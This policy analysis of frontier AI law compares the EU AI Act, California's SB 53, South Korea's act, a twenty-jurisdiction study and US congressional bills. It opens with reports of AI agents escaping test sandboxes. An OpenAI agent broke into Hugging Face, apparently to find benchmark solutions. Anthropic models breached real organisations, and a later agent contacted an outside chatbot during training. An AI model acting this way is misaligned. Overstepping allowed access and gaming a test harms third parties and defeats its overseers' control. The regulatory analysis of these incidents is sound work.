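In July 2026 OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agent being tested ran with reduced safeguards on a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It was supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated test environment, but it reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

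Hugging Face's investigators think the agent guessed that the platform might hold solutions to the benchmark and searched for them instead of doing the task. They reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Two flaws in the platform's dataset software exposed stored credentials and let outsiders run their own code. The only customer content the agent reached was five datasets that seemed linked to this benchmark or a similar one.

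The public first heard about the attack on 16 July from its victim, Hugging Face, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its own models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had broken into real organisations during tests, after a configuration mistake left the test environments connected to the internet.

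Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to a Reuters report published by Financial Express as *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The report describes these briefings as voluntary, so they are weak evidence that the reporting duty works. OpenAI has signed the Code, which gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met that deadline, if it applied, because the dates when it discovered the breach and informed the Commission are not public.

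In California, OpenAI may have had no duty to report the break-in. Nobody died or was injured, so it could count as a critical safety incident only under the clause on models that deceive their developers. ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception might not apply. But someone would still have to show that the agent had deceived OpenAI, and not simply escaped by a route that nobody was monitoring. Arnold and Llerena argue that the case shows a need for better rules on sharing information. That seems right, because an AI agent spent days attacking another company and regulators may have had no legal right to be told.

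The case gives some support to the thresholds themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic are the kind of developer the laws are meant to cover, and the failure was in the rules on what they must report. The support is limited because large laboratories run more tests and attract more journalists, and a similar accident at a small company might never come to light.

### Does the AI Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

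The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to these activities. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's main architects, also read it this way and want to close the gap. They also regret that the EU dropped its plan to make AI companies liable for the damage they cause.

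The Commission disagrees. An official told Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such a model to a virus that escapes from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

The Commission has a better case than Scannell allows, at least for one of the models. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, so the exemption for models that have not reached the market fits it poorly. Article 55 also requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The case is harder to make for the unreleased model. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but legislators presumably had planned trials in mind rather than escapes. OpenAI could also argue that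 the break-in happened about three weeks before the Commission could fine anyone. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, and no case has reached it.

The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained in late July that Europe had been silent about the incident. The AI Office has since judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered to be insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny. Benifei's objection still applies. He said in Key4biz's *AI Act e obblighi di trasparenza* that authorities too often learn of problems from the companies themselves, and he wants the AI Office to get access to models and test them independently. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AFP that the rules suit the situation well. So far, the Act has given the Commission a way to demand answers after an incident, but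 there is no evidence that it made the tests safer beforehand.

OpenAI has since announced more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. Any company embarrassed in this way would probably have done the same without the law, so the changes are only weak evidence of its effect.

### California's first year

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, critics alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety framework, which the law requires large developers to do. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, according to the Intelligibberish blog post *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode objected that the company should have followed the framework or updated it before the release. There is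 no public sign that the attorney general acted on the complaint.

Whoever was right, the dispute shows how a developer could benefit from writing a vague framework. A court could address this by interpreting ambiguous wording against the company, but no court has yet had the chance to do so.

California's main action so far relies on older law. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated California's Unfair Competition Law. Press accounts of the suit mention no claim under SB 53.

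Bonta is asking for a court order forcing OpenAI to change its practices, plus $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If each of the roughly 80 incidents in the complaint counted as one violation by both defendants, the total would be about $400,000, less than the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. The number of violations could be much higher or lower, but the order matters more than the penalties for a company of OpenAI's size.

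California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80. An incident was not necessarily a successful attack, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. If the figures are right, the investigation uncovered about three times as many incidents as the company had voluntarily disclosed. It is unclear how many of them OpenAI also reported confidentially under SB 53, or was required to report.

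In an alleged incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. The company's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until people stepped in. A duty to publish a framework does little about such a failure unless someone checks whether the controls work.

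Other legal action has relied on general law. Bot Mutiny reports that the US Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. This partly supports the view that existing law can deal with AI. General law reached a frontier developer when the frontier statute apparently did not, although only after the harm had occurred.

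KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in September the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois statutes asked the leading laboratories to negotiate an industry-wide safety pact with independent verification. The legislators said the pact would add to legislation and was needed because the technology was probably moving faster than governments could.

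### South Korea

South Korea has almost no enforcement record to judge. The science ministry promised at least a year without most investigations and fines, so the grace period runs until 22 January 2027 at the earliest. Min quotes ministry documents that describe its intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". In January the ministry said that no model met the criteria for Article 32, and there is no public sign that any model has become subject to it since.

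Companies are still unsure whether other parts of the act apply to them. At a seminar in Seoul on 16 November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won gave the example of a bank that assesses loans with AI it built itself. The bank might argue that it has no duties because it provides loans, not AI (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). A grace period can help settle such questions, but it cannot show whether the safety duty works, because companies file nothing under a duty that covers no model, whatever the fine.

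### Evidence due in 2027

California's emergency office should publish its first anonymised summary of incident reports in 2027. A low count could normally mean either few incidents or poor reporting, but in 2026 a single company told investigators about more than 80 incidents. If the summary lists only a handful of reports for that year, either the legal definition leaves out most losses of control or companies are not reporting them. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, the state may also pass individual reports to the legislature, which could find out which explanation is right.

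New York will provide a second comparison, because many of the same companies will have to file in both states. New York has a shorter deadline and a dedicated office to run the law. If that office asks more questions or finds more errors in the same reports, other states would have a good reason to pay for one.

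## Deciding what to enact in other countries and in the US Congress

Most governments now considering AI laws have no frontier developer in their country. They can't inspect a model during training or withhold a licence from its developer, so they have to rely on controlling what people, firms and public bodies in their own markets may use. The US Congress can regulate most of the leading developers directly, but its members disagree about how much control to take and whether state laws should remain in force.

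### What twenty jurisdictions have on the books

The August 2026 working paper by Schwab and colleagues covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Brazil, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. As of 30 July 2026, none of them was home to a company that had trained a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations, according to outside estimates. The UK presumably counts as having no such company because London-based Google DeepMind belongs to an American company.

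Five researchers read the original texts of laws, guidance, strategies and bills. They recorded each provision on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded it as a finding when a completed search found nothing. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

Sixteen of the twenty address at least three of these four subjects, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. One long strategy document can contribute dozens of provisions, but counting documents instead gives almost the same share, with about 20 of the 101 binding. Fifteen of those 20 impose duties without defining general-purpose AI.

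Only the EU and South Korea use a capability threshold. Most of the others describe the models in words, often by the type of content they produce, so a small image generator can fit the description just as well as a frontier model. Schwab and colleagues also say that both the EU and Korea have the power to designate models. That is doubtful for Korea, because law-firm summaries of its decree list three conditions but no such power, and a bill from this summer would create one.

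According to the paper's abstract, only the EU has binding evaluation requirements for model developers. The body of the paper also counts Article 30 of Korea's act, so it is safer to say that at most two of the twenty jurisdictions do. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are in binding law, and 90 allow companies or agencies to assess themselves. Only the EU has a binding requirement in force for AI providers to report serious incidents.

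The study has limits that the researchers mostly acknowledge. It records what texts require, not what companies and officials do. The researchers chose which jurisdictions to include, so the percentages don't represent the world as a whole, and they left out defence and national security. They also based their categories partly on the EU AI Act, which was bound to make the EU look complete. This affects the finding about binding law less, because whether a text is binding doesn't depend on the categories.

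### Copying the threshold or relying on the EU

A country in this position could copy the threshold. At 10^26 operations, the law would cover only foreign companies, which would make it easy to pass but hard to enforce. The country would also need staff to read what developers file, and even the EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July. A cheaper option would be to require developers to submit the same safety framework, model report and incident notices they already give the EU's AI Office.

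Another option is to enact nothing for developers and rely on the EU's rules to improve models everywhere. EU data protection rules had this kind of influence abroad, often called the "Brussels effect", and Schwab and colleagues review the dispute over whether it will happen again with AI. Christoph (2026) argues that companies rebuilt their data systems to satisfy the EU and then had no reason to keep weaker ones elsewhere, whereas an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and write the full documentation only for Europe. Christoph allows an exception for frontier models, where safeguards may require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda (2025) argues instead that the Code of Practice becomes the worldwide baseline for companies that signed it, because its safety measures apply to the model and separate versions for each market would cost too much.

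The policy researcher Anton Leicht is more sceptical. According to the paper, he argues that the AI Act has faltered through repeated delays, that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that Washington treats control over American AI as a strategic matter. Technology rules spread abroad when few politicians were paying attention, but that time has passed. He concludes that these countries gain little from trying to constrain frontier development, and would do better to govern how people and companies use the models.

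Leicht's argument about delay is only partly right, because the duties on general-purpose models started on time. The argument about enforcement is stronger, since the Commission has sent information requests but announced no findings. The EU's cybersecurity agency also spent months negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos, which supports the point about Washington.

Schwab and colleagues reply that it isn't yet possible to tell from the published record whether the sceptics are right. They think countries can close many gaps in their own law without waiting for a treaty.

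Only some effects of the EU's rules reach other countries. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with a pathogen, the model keeps that training wherever it is released. But a filter that runs outside the model can be different in each country, and reports to the AI Office stay there. A country that relies on the EU may get a safer model, but it won't learn what the tests found or hear about an incident. To get that information, it would still need an agreement with the Commission or a short law of its own.

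### Regulating use, or testing without power

Many of the twenty already do what Leicht recommends. In the study, 43 evaluation provisions apply to organisations that use AI and 40 to those that provide it. The United Arab Emirates and Japan introduced theirs without needing a new regulator. The Emirati central bank expects the banks it supervises to have outside specialists review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. Japan's 2026 procurement guideline makes companies that sell generative AI to the government pass checks before release and again after a major model update.

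The drawback is that older rules were written for other problems. India's cybersecurity agency has added AI-assisted hacking to the events that organisations must report within six hours. Without such a change, an AI incident that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment may not have to be reported. Rules for banks and ministries also do not cover a person who uses a model at home to plan an attack.

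The UK has put most of its effort into testing. Its AI Security Institute examines frontier models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, but it has no statutory mandate and sees only the models that companies submit. It has produced useful evidence, including its July disclosure of nineteen unsanctioned actions by AI agents across ten test runs, and companies may show more to an institute that can't fine them. But it can't make a developer act on a bad result. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have an evaluation body, and only the EU's has the power to act on what it finds.

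An institute alone is therefore a reasonable start for a country that wants expertise, as long as the institute sends its results to a body with legal powers. That body could be a domestic regulator or, for a small country, the AI Office.

### Choices still open outside the United States

The table gives the position on 30 July 2026, when the study closed.

| Country | Approach | Status |
|---|---|---|
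| Brazil | Bill 2338 of 2023, which would make developers assess risks and report serious incidents | Before the legislature for more than three years |
| Kenya | 2026 bill with mandatory duties for developers and auditors accredited by a regulator | Not passed |
| Chile | 2024 bill with mandatory evaluation by developers and users | Not passed, and experts expect it to go no further in its present form |
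| Nigeria | 2025 digital economy bill with risk assessment and accredited auditors | Not passed |
| UK | Voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute, plus existing regulators | No binding duty on model developers to assess, test or report |
| Japan | Guidance, procurement rules and a general AI statute without fines | In use |

Chile shows the risk of copying another jurisdiction's law. An expert there told Schwab and colleagues that the government's revised text closely followed the EU AI Act, and that academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at the hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported the text either.

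Brazil's bill leaves the deadline for incident reports to sector authorities, so passing it would not by itself set one. The body that administers Brazil's courts has used its existing powers to require reports within 72 hours when generative AI causes harm in the judiciary. The scope of Nigeria's draft needs work. The draft defines generative AI by its output and has no test of size or capability, so heavy duties could fall on very small developers.

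Japan's choice not to impose fines may matter less than it appears to for Japanese companies. An expert interviewed for the study said that companies read ministry guidance as an instruction to "obey", which is plausible for a Japanese company that will need the ministry's goodwill next year. But a foreign laboratory that trains the model and has no government contracts has much less to lose.

### The White House Accord and the approvals already happening

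US federal policy is formally voluntary. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may give the government early access to frontier models for up to 30 days. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing.

In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia and President Trump signed what Tam, in *United States*, calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as largely voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire the external auditors, but the deadline is not legally binding.

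The US government already seems to influence model releases. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, notes that OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It also cites a July Axios report that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch. The think tank links OpenAI's cooperation to the export controls that the government had used against Anthropic. That link is an inference, but requesting a restriction and later permitting a broad launch looks a lot like licensing without a statute. A developer in this position has no published standard to meet and no clear way to appeal.

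### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals to replace this arrangement with law, none of which has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
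| Sponsors and stage | Rep. Trahan; revision outlined 19 November | Sen. Schiff; announced 3 December | Reps. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer; discussion draft | Signed in September |
| Who is covered | In the July version, developers above 10^26 operations, with heavier tiers | Developers of the most advanced AI | Frontier developers | Companies that signed |
| Who tests or audits | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Internal and external auditors |
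| Standard to meet | No binding federal safety standards | Conditions for approval | Safety standards set by government | Voluntary commitments |
| Release | Government may block it | Needs approval | Testing first; Commerce Secretary may block it | No approval required |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive | Unaffected |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the clearest coverage test. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, describes the bill's three tiers, which start at 10^26 operations and then depend on a company's revenue and AI spending. Every frontier developer would publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents. Large developers would also report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and very large ones would also need independent verification. *Frontier Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office,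 puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day violation could therefore cost $30 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. It is unclear whether the revised bill keeps these tiers and penalties.

The sponsors describe the other two bills more loosely. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, refers to frontier models and laboratories but gives no figure. Schiff's release, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to the "most advanced" and most dangerous development. A company can't tell from either description whether it is covered and will have to check the definitions in the bills.

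A numerical threshold is not necessarily a good test. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill, would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million the year before. If a new model counts as a new system, the act would not cover it at launch, because it would have no earnings from the previous year. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. The sponsors introduced it two days after the disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

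### Whether release needs approval

The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing a covered model, while the FRONTIER Act would allow the release unless the government intervened. The SAFE AI Act falls between them. Evaluators would test each model before release and before the company used it internally, and the model would have to meet federal standards. Testing before internal use is an advantage over rules that start at release.

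Any system of prior review needs a rule for what happens if the regulator doesn't finish in time. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduced in November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model and allow one 30-day extension. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Sixty days would use up about two-thirds of the three-month lead that the best closed models have over the best open-weight one, so developers have good reason to want a deadline. But with automatic release, a developer could release a dangerous model because an understaffed agency hadn't finished reviewing it.

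Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. This argument is strong for weapons, where some of the relevant knowledge is secret, but weaker for checking whether a company followed its own procedures, which an outside auditor can do without classified information.

The SAFE AI Act also covers more than the release of models. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require limits on how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

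Their main criticism is that most of the bill would start only 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately. If training compute keeps growing about 4.5-fold a year, the largest runs will be nearly ten times bigger by the time most of the duties apply, so a compute threshold fixed at enactment would need revising before it was first used.

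Under any of these bills, the new regulator would decide much of the detail. According to *The Frontier Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, the July bill would have an under secretary of commerce write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, license the verification organisations and define "substantial modification". California's SB 53 leaves that last phrase undefined. Although the federal bill assigns all this work, it creates the office to do it in a single line of its definitions.

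### What happens to state law

The sponsors have changed their position on state law quickly. In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act that would have overridden state rules on AI model development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called its safety framework the best federal proposal yet but judged the draft harmful overall because of that clause. The version of the FRONTIER Act that the two representatives introduced in July would still have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a Senate draft in September also combined a power to block unsafe models with a clause overriding state AI laws.

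Trahan's revision would instead keep state laws that protect people more and override only weaker ones. It came two weeks after Democrats won both chambers, which probably explains part of the change. Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined the new version.

The best argument for overriding state law is that developers would otherwise face fifty sets of rules. For now this is mostly a forecast, since the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois share their thresholds and much of their wording. A federal minimum raises a different problem, because someone has to decide whether a state's law is stronger than the federal one. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is plainly stricter than a federal deadline of 15 days, but it is much harder to rank a state law with a short deadline and a narrow definition of an incident against a federal law with a longer deadline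 and a broader definition.

Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to start again in the next one. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Under the Senate's usual 60-vote rule, they would need four Republican votes to pass a bill. If Trump vetoed it, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has any Republican sponsors so far, and it has one.

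### Clauses a drafter has to settle

- The figure that decides who is covered, and who may change it. Under the SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait, a fixed number could be out of date before the duties start.
- Whether a revenue test looks at the whole company or one product. The Kill Switch Act's wording could leave out a new model in its first year.
- Which documents a foreign developer must hand over. A country that relies on the EU's safeguards still needs its own access to the test results and incident reports.
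- What an authority may do after a bad test. The UK's institute can't compel a change, while the Commerce Secretary could block a release under the SAFE AI Act.
- Whether a developer needs approval or may release a model unless someone objects, and what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline.
- Who receives an incident report, which events require one, how soon it is due and what the penalty is. Brazil's bill leaves the deadline open, and the Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during tests.
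- Which state or regional laws survive, and who decides whether one is stronger than the national law.
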